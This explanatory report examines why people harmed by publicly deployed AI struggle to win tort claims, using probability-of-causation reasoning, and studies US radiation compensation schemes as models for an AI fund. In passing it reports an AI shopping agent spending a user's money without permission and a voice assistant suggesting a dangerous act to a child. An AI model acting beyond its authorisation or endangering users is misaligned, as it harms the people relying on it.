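# Compensating people harmed by AI systems deployed on the public

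## Why people harmed by a widely used technology often cannot win in court

People injured by a technology usually seek compensation by suing under tort law, which covers harm that one person wrongfully causes another. Artificial intelligence (AI) falls under the same rules as cars, drugs and ladders. Someone who blames a chatbot for a breakdown, or an automated assistant for money missing from an account, has to find a defendant and prove a case against it. For a few earlier technologies, governments have also set up compensation funds, which cover people who lived near nuclear tests, nuclear workers and people with vaccine injuries. Any argument for doing the same with AI starts from the weaknesses of ordinary lawsuits, most of which concern proof.

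### What a claimant has to prove

The most common claim is negligence. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury of a kind the law recognises. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between the two is direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated harm of that sort.

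Some claims fall under strict liability, which makes a party legally responsible for harm regardless of the care it took. The best-known form covers defective products, but claimants must still prove that the product had a defect and that the defect, rather than something else, hurt them.

Civil courts decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, which means a fact counts as proved if it is more likely than not to be true. The court then treats a proved fact as certain and an unproved one as false. Judges know this produces mistakes. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips accepted that some defendants will pay for damage they did not cause, while others will escape liability for damage they did.

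In most accidents this hardly matters, because nobody disputes what caused an injury such as a cyclist's broken leg. It matters a great deal for diffuse harm, which is spread over many people whose injuries could each have had another cause. The standard example is cancer after radiation exposure, because a tumour looks the same whatever caused it.

### When the risk rises but does not double

Suppose 100 people in every 100,000 would develop an illness anyway, and exposure to a product raises the number to 130. The product has made 30 more people ill, but no test can tell which of the 130 patients they are. Each patient can show only a 30 in 130 chance, or about 23%, that the product was responsible. This figure is the probability of causation, the estimated chance that a given exposure, and not something else, caused a person's illness. Because it is below 50%, all 130 patients lose in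 court.

The general formula uses relative risk, the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. Here it is 130/100, or 1.3. The excess relative risk is whatever lies above 1, so 0.3. The National Cancer Institute's *Interactive RadioEpidemiological Program*, a US government calculator for cancers that follow radiation exposure, divides the one by the other:

probability of causation = excess relative risk ÷ (1 + excess relative risk)

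With the numbers above, that is 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23%. The result passes 50% only if the excess relative risk is greater than 1, meaning the exposure more than doubles the risk. Lawyers call this the "doubles the risk" test. The table shows this test for a background rate of 100 cases per 100,000.

| Cases per 100,000 exposed people | Relative risk | Probability of causation | Outcome if every patient sues on the statistics alone |
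|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1.3 | 23% | All lose, including 30 whom the product made ill |
| 190 | 1.9 | 47% | All lose, including 90 whom the product made ill |
| 210 | 2.1 | 52% | All win, including 100 who would have been ill anyway |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90% | All win, including 100 who would have been ill anyway |

Between the second and third rows, the harm grows by 20 cases, and the defendant goes from owing nothing to owing full damages to 210 people. These lawsuits give a company whose product adds 90 cases per 100,000 no financial reason to reduce that number. The number of people harmed without compensation grows with the number of users. If ten million people use the product in the first row, it makes 3,000 of them ill and the company pays none of them.

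*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the scientific manual for US judges, describes this complaint about all-or-nothing damages and a remedy, proportional payment. Each of the 130 patients would receive 23% of full damages, so the company would pay in total for 30 illnesses. Judge Richard Posner has argued for a similar approach, but as of 2011 no US court had adopted it for toxic substances. Proportional payment would also compensate each of the 30 people whose illness the company caused for less than a quarter of their loss.

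A real case shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Enid Costello worked from 1966 to 1984 at a factory in Ellesmere Port, in north-west England, where her employer wrongly exposed staff to asbestos dust. She died in 2006 of mesothelioma, a cancer almost always caused by asbestos. But everyone breathes in a little asbestos from the air, and her exposure at work had been light. The trial judge found that it raised her risk from 24 cases per million to 28.39, an increase of 18%. By the formula, the probability that her exposure at work caused the cancer is about 15%, and the judge dismissed the claim.

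The higher courts reversed the trial judge by applying a special rule that English judges had created in 2002 because science could not establish how mesothelioma starts in any one patient. According to the legal site InsureReinsure, victims need only show a material increase in risk, not a doubling, and the threshold for "material" is low. In 2006 the UK's highest court had limited each employer's share of the damages to its share of the risk, but Parliament promptly overrode that limit for mesothelioma. The company was therefore liable for all the damages for Mrs Costello's death, even though the chance that it had caused her death was 15%. Under the ordinary rule it would have owed nothing. Lord Phillips called the combination of the special rule and the legislation draconian, but left it in place because Parliament had chosen it.

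### How far to trust the 23%

The doubling rule comes from law rather than epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Green and colleagues stress that applying group statistics to a single patient goes beyond what epidemiology can do, and that many epidemiologists resist doing so. US courts disagree about the rule. Some require a doubled risk, while others treat the figure as one piece of evidence among several.

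A group average can hide large differences in risk between people. Green and colleagues quote an example in which an average relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for a tenth of the population with a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. Based on the average, the probability that the exposure caused a claimant's harm is 33%, so every claimant loses. The probability is actually 80% for the vulnerable tenth and 9% for the rest. Anyone who could prove they belonged to the vulnerable group ought to win, but the evidence needed to identify that group may not exist yet.

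Ruling out other causes has a similar effect. Suppose heredity accounts for half the background cases of an illness, and a patient can show that it did not cause theirs. In the opening example, the 30 extra cases would then be compared with 50 background cases instead of 100, and the probability of causation would rise from 23% to 38%. The patient would still lose, but with heredity ruled out, a relative risk just above 1.5 would be enough to win.

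The formula may also understate the harm. Broadbent (2015), a philosopher commenting on a South Korean tobacco judgment in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, argues that it gives only a lower bound. Smoking may have caused lung cancer in some smokers who would have developed it anyway. It may have made others ill years earlier, which group studies of most chronic diseases cannot detect. A relative risk below 2 therefore leaves open whether the exposure probably caused the illness, but a claimant who has only the statistics loses, because the claimant carries the burden of proof.

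All of this assumes that somebody has measured the risk. Radiation has a physical dose, and officials can sometimes reconstruct a worker's exposure decades later. Hours of conversation with a chatbot are a poor measure of exposure, since the harm presumably depends on what the system wrote and to whom. Green and colleagues also warn that a risk estimate holds only for people whose circumstances resemble those of the people studied. Chatbots keep changing, so a study of last year's model may not apply well to this year's.

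### What AI adds to the problem

Even when a case concerns a single incident, the claimant may be unable to show what went wrong inside the system. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to how machine learning works. Programmers do not write the system's rules. They fit a large mathematical model to data, and the model picks up statistical associations that may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Few people can explain a given output afterwards. Several companies may also have contributed to the system, from those that collected and labelled the data to the one that built the final product. The paper, by researchers mostly at the European Commission, deals with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, so it applies more directly to physical machines than to chatbots. But its argument that an expert would struggle to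 prove fault or defect, even with the defendant's cooperation and full access to documents, training data and logs, applies to chatbots too.

Breach is also hard to prove. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that AI developers have no settled standards of practice, so courts have little to measure their conduct against. Haykel also points to rules that limit recovery when the claimant shares the blame. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Another 33 states bar claimants whose share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state.

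In February 2025 Operator, an experimental OpenAI program that carries out tasks on websites, spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission. OpenAI had built safeguards against unapproved purchases. But the reporter had logged the program into his grocery account, which held his payment details, and a Maryland court could find him slightly careless for doing so and award him nothing.

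The missing standards stem from how companies release these systems. Live deployment is the use of an AI system by or on the public while its developer is still learning how it behaves. Critics describe this as testing AI on the public. Developers do test before release, but they openly state that the tests are incomplete. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," OpenAI writes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), adding that test conditions never perfectly match actual use. OpenAI was discussing a limited internal trial that it paused when the model misbehaved, but the reasoning is general. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quotes an earlier OpenAI statement of the same policy, "iterative deployment", which holds that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI also argues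 there that the policy gives society time to adapt and brings people the benefits sooner.

Releasing an AI system gradually and monitoring it closely probably does less damage than releasing it all at once, but it complicates negligence claims. A claimant can argue that a company that expects surprises has foreseen harm. The company can answer that it could not have foreseen this particular harm, and that a careful staged release is reasonable care when nobody knows enough to do better. If the court agrees with the company, there is no breach, and the injured person bears the loss from which the company learned. Proposals for an AI compensation fund raise the question of whether that person is still morally owed something.

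### Who gets hurt, and where their claims fail

Many AI mistakes are easy to prove. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. He won his claim before a Canadian tribunal, which held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him. The claims that fail tend to be of four kinds, each with a different weakness.

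Injury to a user is the kind of harm closest to an ordinary product case. In 2021 an Amazon Alexa speaker suggested that a child touch a penny to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. Had the child done so and been burned, cause would have been easy to prove, because the burn would have come within minutes of the suggestion. Cause is harder to prove when a user develops depression or addiction, or dies by suicide, after months of conversation. Even if the transcript survives, these harms are diffuse, because each has many possible causes and the user may have been unwell beforehand.

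Bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a falling delivery drone, never chose to use the system. Nobody can blame them for misusing it, which removes the shared-fault problem. But they have no account or records, and the company they are suing holds everything that might explain the failure.

Claims over fraud committed with an unidentified AI model fail at an earlier stage. Suppose a thief uses an AI tool to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, and the victim sends money. The thief is usually out of reach or unable to pay damages. The victim might sue the toolmaker instead, but would have to prove which company made the tool. If four companies' tools could equally well have produced the call, each is only 25% likely to be the source, and the balance of probabilities requires more than 50%, so the claim fails against all four.

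A claim for lost income may fail even with perfect evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, where there is no physical injury or property damage. Negligence law would therefore probably not recognise the loss of an illustrator whose commissions dry up. Even if it did, she would have to separate the effect of AI from that of a bad year in publishing.

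### Funds, presumptions and deadlines

Legislators have three main devices for repairing these failures, and each moves the cost of mistakes from one party to another.

A no-fault fund pays injured people without requiring them to prove breach, meaning that someone was careless. It can also spare them the expense of a trial and, if it has its own money, protect them when the defendant cannot pay. In exchange, the fund is often the exclusive remedy, meaning that it replaces the right to sue. A fund does not by itself settle who was harmed by the product. If it kept the courts' 50% test, it would turn away the same 130 patients, though faster. Whoever finances the fund, whether taxpayers, the industry or the industry's customers, bears the cost of mistaken payments, while injured people who are mistakenly refused go uncompensated.

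A presumption of causation treats the cause as proved once a claimant shows simpler facts, such as exposure and a listed illness. In the opening example, it would pay all 130 patients, including the 30 whom the product made ill and 100 others, who would receive 77% of the money. The NCRP (1992), a US scientific council on radiation protection, suggested that the probability of causation could be used to judge the merit of such a presumption. Here that probability is 23%, and the 77% is the remainder. Legislators may well accept this, since the alternative is to refuse 30 people with good claims, but they should know the ratio before they choose.

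Many presumptions are rebuttable, meaning the other side can defeat them with evidence, such as evidence of a strong hereditary cause. This matters less for diffuse harm, because usually nobody has evidence about the individual, so whoever must produce it loses. A presumption can also cover the wrong element of a claim. Haykel proposes that developers should be presumed liable, subject to rebuttal, once a claimant shows that an injury resulted from an AI agent's departure from accepted reliability methods. That would make fault easier to prove, but the claimant would still have to prove causation first.

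A claim that would otherwise succeed can fail because it was filed too late. A limitation period sets the time within which a claim must be filed. If it starts at exposure, it can expire before a slow-developing injury is detectable. Lord Phillips put the usual gap between breathing asbestos and the first malignant cell at 30 years or more, with at least another five before doctors can diagnose the cancer. A discovery rule instead starts the period when the person learns, or should have learned, of the injury and its cause. The defendant may then have to defend old conduct after records have been lost and witnesses have died. To limit that burden, many legislatures add a repose period, after which no claim can be brought even if the harm has not yet been discovered. This bars claims by people whose injuries surface too late. Mrs Costello left the factory in 1984 and died in 2006. A ten-year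 repose period starting on her last day there would have ended her claim in 1994.

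## The US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act: payment by place and illness

The US Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990 in response to cancers among people near US nuclear tests, but only after claimants had failed to win compensation in court. Under the Act, the government pays a fixed sum to people who lived downwind of the tests, took part in them or worked with uranium, and who later developed an illness on a list. Claimants don't have to show that radiation caused the illness. By November 2026 the Justice Department, which runs the scheme, had approved more than 56,000 claims worth over $3.7 billion.

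### How the lawsuits failed

Between January 1951 and July 1962 the United States exploded 100 nuclear weapons at or above ground level at the Nevada Test Site, about 65 miles north of Las Vegas. The wind carried radioactive dust, called fallout, over ranches and small towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, assured residents that they were safe, and in 1957 it handed out a booklet advising them not to worry about fallout. Time magazine, reporting on a later court ruling, wrote that officials had set up few radiation sensors and had often operated them improperly.

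Ranchers who blamed the tests for the deaths of their sheep lost in court in 1956. Congressional hearings in 1979 produced evidence that the Commission had acted deceptively in 1956. According to the podcast Tales from the 10th, the judge then reopened the case, but a higher court reversed his decision.

Also in 1979, nearly 1,200 people sued the government over about 500 deaths and injuries. Before the trial, a government task force looked for an option between fighting each claim and paying everyone. It agreed unanimously that fallout had "in all probability caused a small number of cases of death or disease" and that the government should accept responsibility for them. According to the journalist Susan Stranaham, the White House promptly disbanded the task force.

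Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as samples for the rest. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Allen v. United States* (1984), he counted 98 witnesses and more than 1,692 exhibits. He ruled nearly five years after the suit began and found that officials had been negligent. He decided 14 claims for the government and nine against it, leaving one open, according to the Tenth Circuit's ruling on appeal, *Irene H. Allen v. United States* (1987). The same officials had been careless towards all 24 people, so the outcomes probably differed mostly because of the evidence about each illness. Ball (1985), in *The Problems and Prospects of Fashioning a Remedy for Radiation Injury Plaintiffs*, explained that a plaintiff may have no better evidence than a statistical rise in illness in a particular area.

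The nine winners lost on appeal in 1987. US law lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but not over "discretionary functions", roughly officials' policy choices. The appeal judges applied that exception to the running of the tests, so they never had to decide what had caused the cancers. According to LSU Law's *Atomic Fallout Cases*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Uranium miners and their families had also sued federal agencies, for failing to warn them of the dangers underground. In August 1985 the judges in *Begay v. United States* threw out their case under the same exception.

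The government's immunity from lawsuits makes the Act a limited guide for compensating people harmed by AI. Easier rules of proof would not have helped people who could not sue, so Congress opened their only route to payment. AI companies have no such immunity, so an AI fund would compete with lawsuits that sometimes succeed.

The Act became law in October 1990. In the current text of the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), Congress apologises on behalf of the nation and calls the payments "partial restitution" for burdens that people bore for the whole country. The scheme rests on a presumption, stated in the Act's findings, that fallout caused excess cancers among the people exposed to it.

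### What each group has to show

Congress last amended the Act in July 2025, and it now covers four groups. The table summarizes the rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026).

| Group | Place and time | Illness | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downwinders, who lived near the tests | At least a year between 21 January 1951 and 6 November 1962, or all of 30 June to 31 July 1962, in Utah, Idaho, New Mexico or listed parts of Nevada and Arizona. In New Mexico the year may fall as early as 24 September 1944 | Leukaemia at least two years after first exposure, or one of 18 other cancers at least five years after | $100,000 |
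| Onsite participants | Took part in an above-ground US test, or in certain work afterwards such as cleaning contaminated ships and aircraft | As for downwinders | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | At least a year in mining, milling, ore transport, core drilling or clean-up in 11 listed states between 1942 and 1990. Miners may instead show a set level of radon exposure | Lung or kidney cancer, chronic kidney disease, or certain lung diseases such as silicosis | $100,000 |
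| Neighbours of waste from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | At least two years since January 1949 living, working or attending school in listed postal districts of Alaska, Kentucky, Missouri or Tennessee | The downwinders' cancers, plus bone and kidney cancer, at least two years after first exposure | $50,000, or out-of-pocket medical costs if these are higher. $25,000 to the spouse or children if the person has died |

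The Department cannot rebut the presumption with evidence of another cause, such as a claimant's family history or, in a case of lung cancer, 40 years of smoking. Congress wrote its few medical exceptions into the list itself. For example, the list omits Hodgkin's disease, and it excludes liver cancer if the patient shows signs of cirrhosis or hepatitis B. The minimum delays also exclude cancers that radiation is unlikely to have caused, because a tumour that appears a few months after the first exposure almost certainly began before it.

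The Justice Department subtracts any court award or settlement a person has received for the same radiation, but not workers' compensation. For onsite participants, many of them soldiers, it also subtracts Department of Veterans Affairs payments for radiation illness. These deductions have been small under the current rules. The Justice Department's *Awards to Date 08/28/2026* (2026) lists a total of $6,965,015 for 70 approved participants, which averages about $500 per person below the full sum.

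### One downwinder's claim

A hypothetical claimant lived in Cedar City, Utah, from September 1955 to June 1958, while she was at primary school. In August 2024, aged 77, she was diagnosed with breast cancer. She could not apply because the Act had expired and the Department had closed the scheme to new claims that June. Congress revived the Act on 4 July 2025, and she filed through the online portal on 2 February 2026.

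A woman with breast cancer who claims under the Act has to prove where she lived, when she lived there and what illness she has. She lived for almost three years in Utah, which is a listed area, and uploads a scan of a school record to prove her address. Her pathology report confirms that the cancer started in the breast, as the rules require, and it appeared more than 60 years after she first arrived. Under the Justice Department's regulations, officials treat someone who lived in a listed area as present for the whole of that time, so she doesn't have to account for summers spent elsewhere. If the record is ambiguous, officials must resolve any reasonable doubt in her favour.

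The Department has 12 months to decide her claim. On 1 June it asks for a certified copy of the school record, which the school district takes three months to find. Those months don't count, so the deadline moves from 2 February 2027 to early May. According to the Congressional Research Service, her claim succeeds automatically if that date passes without a decision. The Act itself is less clear, because its sentence on automatic awards follows one about appeals and, read literally, could apply only to appeals.

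Officials must pay within six weeks of approving her claim. She receives $100,000 free of federal income tax, and a lawyer can charge her no more than 2%, plus expenses. If she accepts the money, she gives up any claim against the government or its contractors over the fallout. The Act is therefore an exclusive remedy only for people who accept payment, although the *Allen* appeal had already left them little chance of winning in court. If she dies before she is paid, her husband receives the money, provided they had been married for at least a year. Her children, parents, grandchildren and grandparents are next in line, in that order, but siblings receive nothing, even if they nursed her.

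If officials deny her claim, she has 60 days to appeal to another official in the Department, who should answer within 90 days. She can then go to a federal court, but the judge reviews only the existing file and can overturn the decision only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. She may also submit the claim again, up to three times.

No one estimates the chance that fallout caused her cancer. Breast cancer is common among women who have never been near Utah. A court that required proof that fallout had doubled her risk would probably have rejected her claim.

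### Where the map goes wrong

A residence rule works well only if the areas it covers match where the fallout landed, and the Act's areas have matched it only loosely. Until 2025 the list included ten counties in southern Utah but left out Salt Lake City and all of Idaho. Yet in 1997 the National Cancer Institute had estimated people's average thyroid doses of radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests in each county of the continental United States, and several of the highest were in Idaho and Montana. Idaho was added 28 years later. Montana is still not covered, and neither is Las Vegas, because the listed part of its county lies north-east of the city.

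The qualifying dates also match exposure to fallout poorly. A family that lived in Utah from January 1959 to January 1961 qualifies, although the United States exploded no weapon above ground in Nevada between the end of October 1958 and July 1962. Some older fallout would still have been on the ground. A family that lived there from January to November 1957 does not qualify, although the largest above-ground test at the Nevada site, equivalent to 74,000 tons of TNT, took place that July.

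People who lived near the first nuclear explosion waited longest to become eligible. The United States tested the bomb at the Trinity site near Alamogordo, New Mexico, on 16 July 1945. The 1990 Act covered New Mexico's uranium miners, but families living around the site could not claim as downwinders until 4 July 2025, almost 80 years after the test. Most of those who were adults in 1945 had died by then. Their children or grandchildren can apply in their place if they can find the required documents.

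Guam, a US island territory in the western Pacific, is still not covered by the scheme. The United States carried out 106 of its nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 2005 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that measurable fallout had reached Guam and recommended compensating residents in a similar way to downwinders. According to USVI News' *Despite Strong Push for Inclusion, Guam Excluded in Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, the territory's delegate to Congress, James Moylan, called Guam "the forgotten casualty of the nuclear era" and argued for including it until the final hours before the 2025 vote.

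The 2025 amendments also created new boundaries by tying eligibility for Manhattan Project waste exposure to ZIP codes. People exposed to contamination a street outside a listed ZIP code receive nothing. The Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026) quotes the campaign group ReThink Media, which accused Congress of drawing "arbitrary lines on a map" and named excluded communities in seven states and Guam.

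The Act also gives families no claim for exposure to dust that miners brought home. *What The Mines Left Behind* (Wild, 2026) describes how Howard Billiman's children ran to hug him when he came home to Sawmill, Arizona, in work clothes covered with yellow dust. The Act's uranium category covers only the people who did the work, though members of a miner's household can claim if they lived in a listed county during the tests.

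### Flat sums and lost records

Congress never indexed the payments to inflation. Before 2025 a downwinder received $50,000 and an onsite participant $75,000, according to *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*, a clinic's guide to the changes. In 1990, $50,000 bought about as much as $120,000 did in 2025, so the increase to $100,000 did not quite restore the original value of a downwinder's payment. Uranium workers' payment has been $100,000 from the beginning and has lost more than half its value. People paid before the increase cannot claim the difference, because the Act allows only one payment per person.

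Downwinders and onsite participants get no medical cover, but uranium workers automatically receive another $50,000 and full treatment costs for the illness through a separate programme for nuclear workers. A uranium miller with kidney disease therefore receives $150,000 and free treatment, while the woman from Cedar City pays her hospital bills out of her $100,000.

Under the 2025 amendments, waste claimants can receive their out-of-pocket medical costs if these exceed $50,000, but the Department seems to have paid few if any of them this way. Its totals for this group in November 2025 and in April and August 2026 are all exact multiples of $25,000, as one would expect if everybody had received one of the two flat sums.

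Claimants may need a lease, a school register or a payslip from the 1950s to prove where they lived. According to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014), a web page that it still updates, they must hold original or certified records, although they may upload scans at first. The Department refused 25% of claims filed before the 2025 reform, including 16% of those from downwinders, 38% from uranium miners and 41% from onsite participants. Its table gives no reasons, but a miner's work history in several small mines is presumably harder to document than a childhood in one town. The Department's rule of resolving doubts for the claimant does not help someone who has no documents.

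During the lapse, from 10 June 2024 to 4 July 2025, the Department took no new claims, although people continued to develop the listed cancers. The families of people who died in those 13 months can still apply, and in most groups they receive the full amount. The exception is the category for waste claimants, which Congress created only at the end of the lapse. A living waste claimant receives at least $50,000, but the family of someone who died before filing receives $25,000. Any delay in opening a scheme like this one therefore saves the government money, because more people die before they can file.

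### Estimated risk in place of geography

The National Research Council's committee advised Congress in its 2005 report, *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program*, to stop relying on a list of counties and to let people apply wherever in the United States or its territories they had lived during the tests. Officials would estimate each applicant's dose and then the probability of causation, using the method described in the previous section. Applicants from Cedar City would no longer have an advantage over applicants from Montana with the same dose, age and illness.

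The committee also expected few applicants to succeed, because it judged that fallout was unlikely to have contributed substantially to a given cancer at the doses most people received. That judgment is the best evidence that the present scheme mostly pays people whose illness had another cause.

Suppose that fallout raised the rate of a listed cancer in one county by 5%. The probability of causation for each patient is then 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or just under 5%. If 100 patients each receive $100,000, the government spends $10 million. Fallout made about five of them ill, so the government has paid roughly $2.1 million for each person it harmed. A more precise estimate of the risk would not identify which five. If Congress replaced the geographic test with a 50% threshold for the probability of causation, none of the 100 patients would receive compensation, including the five whom fallout made ill.

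The first argument for the simple rule is that it is inexpensive to run. The Department says it aims to settle claims from existing records, quickly and at little expense to either side. In *Allen*, by contrast, the court spent 13 weeks on 24 claims, and the appeal judges then cancelled every award. A system of dose estimates would be cheaper than a trial, but someone would still have to work out what a child ate and drank in 1955. Other governments and programmes have tried dose estimates, including for US nuclear workers and French test victims.

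Any estimate of fallout in a Utah town depends partly on measurements from the 1950s, and Judge Jenkins found that the government took too few and took many of them badly. It seems unfair to refuse a claim for lack of data that the other side was supposed to collect. The same argument applies to AI, since the developer holds the logs and decides how closely to study the harm.

Supporters can add that the payment is not really damages. The government exposed people to a risk without asking them and told them there was none, and the Act's language of burdens and apology fits that idea. But if the wrong lies in imposing the risk, the government owes something to everyone who lived in Cedar City in 1955, including those who stayed healthy. If the wrong lies in causing cancer, it owes nothing to most of the people it pays. Congress took a position between the two. It compensates people who bore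 the risk and then became ill, which keeps the number of payments manageable and directs the money to those who need it. I

think that is defensible for a state that harmed its own citizens in secret, but it does not excuse drawing the lines in the wrong place.

An AI fund could copy the Act's proof of exposure more easily than its list of illnesses. Account records showing which version of a chatbot someone used, and when, would be better evidence of exposure than a school register. Congress had decades of research into radiation and cancer to draw on, whereas a list of injuries from chatbots would have to rest on much thinner evidence.

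### The claims since July 2025

After Congress reopened the scheme, applications came in far faster than the Justice Department could decide them. The figures below cover only claims filed since the 2025 amendments and come from the Department's *Awards to Date 11/17/2025* (2025) and *Awards to Date 04/13/2026* (2026), the August table, and a Justice Department (2026) announcement on 17 November.

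| Date | Filed | Approved | Refused | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | 4,163 | 567 | 0 | 3,596 |
| 13 April 2026 | 24,075 | 3,006 | 1 | 21,068 |
| 28 August 2026 | 51,709 | 9,750 | 46 | 41,913 |
| 17 November 2026 | over 67,000 | over 14,000 | not published | about 53,000, by subtraction |

By the last date, the Department had awarded more than $1 billion under the new rules. Only 46 of its nearly 9,800 decisions by August were refusals, compared with one in four under the old rules. The refusal rate will probably rise, as officials may be approving well-documented claims first and leaving the difficult ones for later.

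Uranium workers were slow to file claims. Cold War Patriots (2026), a group for former nuclear workers, found that uranium workers had filed only 211 new claims by mid-January 2026, although people had expected thousands. By late August they had filed 1,530, while downwinders had filed more than 26,000.

The backlog is now the scheme's main problem. Between late August and mid-November the Department received more than 5,000 claims a month and approved about 1,600. At that pace it would need until the middle of 2029 to clear the existing backlog, even if nobody else applied, though the Department has sped up over the year and may do so again. The fund closes on 31 December 2028, and the Attorney General's duty to decide claims ends on the same day.

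The 12-month limit will start to matter before then. By late August 2027, all 51,709 claims in the August table will be at least a year old, and the Department will have decided about 29,000 of them if it keeps up its recent pace. The Congressional Research Service's reading of the limit implies that the other 20,000 or so would succeed automatically, except those where a request for documents had stopped the 12 months from running. The Department therefore has a reason to ask for more documents, though it may not act on it.

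Congress pays for the awards entirely from general tax revenue, and neither weapons contractors nor mining companies contribute. According to OpenOMB's *Payment to Radiation Exposure Compensation Trust Fund*, the government set aside $2.18 billion for the 2026 financial year. Approving the whole backlog at the average award so far, about $70,000, would cost another $3.7 billion, as much as officials have awarded since 1990.

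### The 2026 bill

Claimants must file by 31 December 2027. This deadline works like a repose period because it does not depend on when a person falls ill. Someone who lived in Cedar City as a baby in 1962 will be 65 at the end of 2027, an age at which many cancers have yet to appear. That person could not claim for a cancer diagnosed in January 2028.

On 17 August 2026 Moylan introduced H.R. 10115, a bill with supporters from both parties. The *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let people file until the end of 2042 and raise the payment for downwinders and waste claimants to $150,000, plus out-of-pocket medical costs. Families of dead waste claimants would also receive $150,000, up from $25,000. People who had already received a smaller sum could claim the difference, which could cost up to $2.7 billion for the 27,316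 downwinders whom the Department paid under the old rules.

The bill would add Guam, Colorado, Montana and the rest of Nevada and Arizona to the areas covered, along with more communities near nuclear waste. It would also move the end of the exposure period for downwinders from 1962 to 1992, the year US testing stopped. The later tests were underground, but radioactive material escaped from some of them. Veterans who cleaned up after the tests would qualify too. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) gives the example of Robert Celestial, a retired army sergeant from Guam whom the army sent to Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific in 1977 to move radioactive debris.

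The bill would do less for claimants with lost records than some descriptions suggest. Officials would have to accept another person's sworn statement about where a claimant lived or worked, but only in addition to other material, so a claim from a family with no papers would probably still fail. The bill summary from the Office of Congressman James Moylan, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), also describes a process for groups to petition for inclusion without waiting for another act of Congress.

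These changes go in the opposite direction from the 2005 advice. The bill would correct the most obvious unfairness in the map and cover people who were exposed at least as much as many existing claimants. But it would also add prostate and skin cancer, two of the most common cancers, and shorten the minimum delay from five years to two, so a larger share of the people it paid would have become ill even without the radiation. Congress could avoid raising that share by widening the map and leaving the list of illnesses unchanged.

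The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists no later action (*Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026*, 2026).

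## US nuclear workers and French test victims: estimating the cause case by case

The US Congress created a more exact compensation scheme for the people who built its nuclear weapons than for those who lived downwind of the tests. Under the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act of 2000, officials estimate how much radiation each worker received and how likely that dose is to have caused the worker's cancer. A French scheme introduced in 2010 presumed that the country's nuclear tests had caused certain illnesses among people who had been nearby, but let the state rebut the presumption case by case. Officials in both countries used the same American software to assess claims. In the United States, about a quarter of the cancers they assessed with it have qualified for payment. France paid fewer than 3% of claimants in the first seven years.

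### How officials reconstruct a dose

A worker with cancer, or the family of one who has died, applies to the Labor Department, which checks the diagnosis and the job history. *Guidelines for Determining the Probability of Causation* (2002), a rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), makes HHS responsible for the science and the Labor Department responsible for deciding the claim. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency within HHS, requests the worker's records from the Energy Department, which is responsible for the weapons plants. NIOSH then estimates the radiation dose to the organ where the cancer began, a step called dose reconstruction.

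Estimating a worker's radiation dose is fairly simple when the records are good. Many workers wore badges that measured radiation from outside the body, and some gave urine samples that revealed plutonium inside it. If a worker has no such results, NIOSH may use those of colleagues or air samples from the building. NIOSH also resolves many doubts in the worker's favour, for example by assuming some exposure where a badge read zero. The claimant receives a draft of the estimate and has to return a form before the case can go ahead. NIOSH has closed 1,018 cases because no form came back, according to *Program Update* (Marion-Moss, 2026), a report by the official who runs the work.

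The Labor Department then enters the doses into a program called NIOSH-IREP, along with the worker's sex, date of birth, type of cancer and year of diagnosis. The program applies the probability of causation formula from the first section but produces a range of answers instead of one.

### Why a claim with a 13% probability can succeed

A worker qualifies if the cancer was "at least as likely as not" related to radiation at work, meaning a probability of causation of 50% or more. Federal regulations (eCFR) require officials to apply this test to the upper 99% credibility limit of the estimate, not its middle. Given the scientific uncertainties, the true probability has only a 1% chance of exceeding that limit. According to the regulations' section *Use of uncertainty analysis in NIOSH-IREP*, these uncertainties include the worker's dose, the relation between dose and cancer, and the use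 of risk figures from one population for another.

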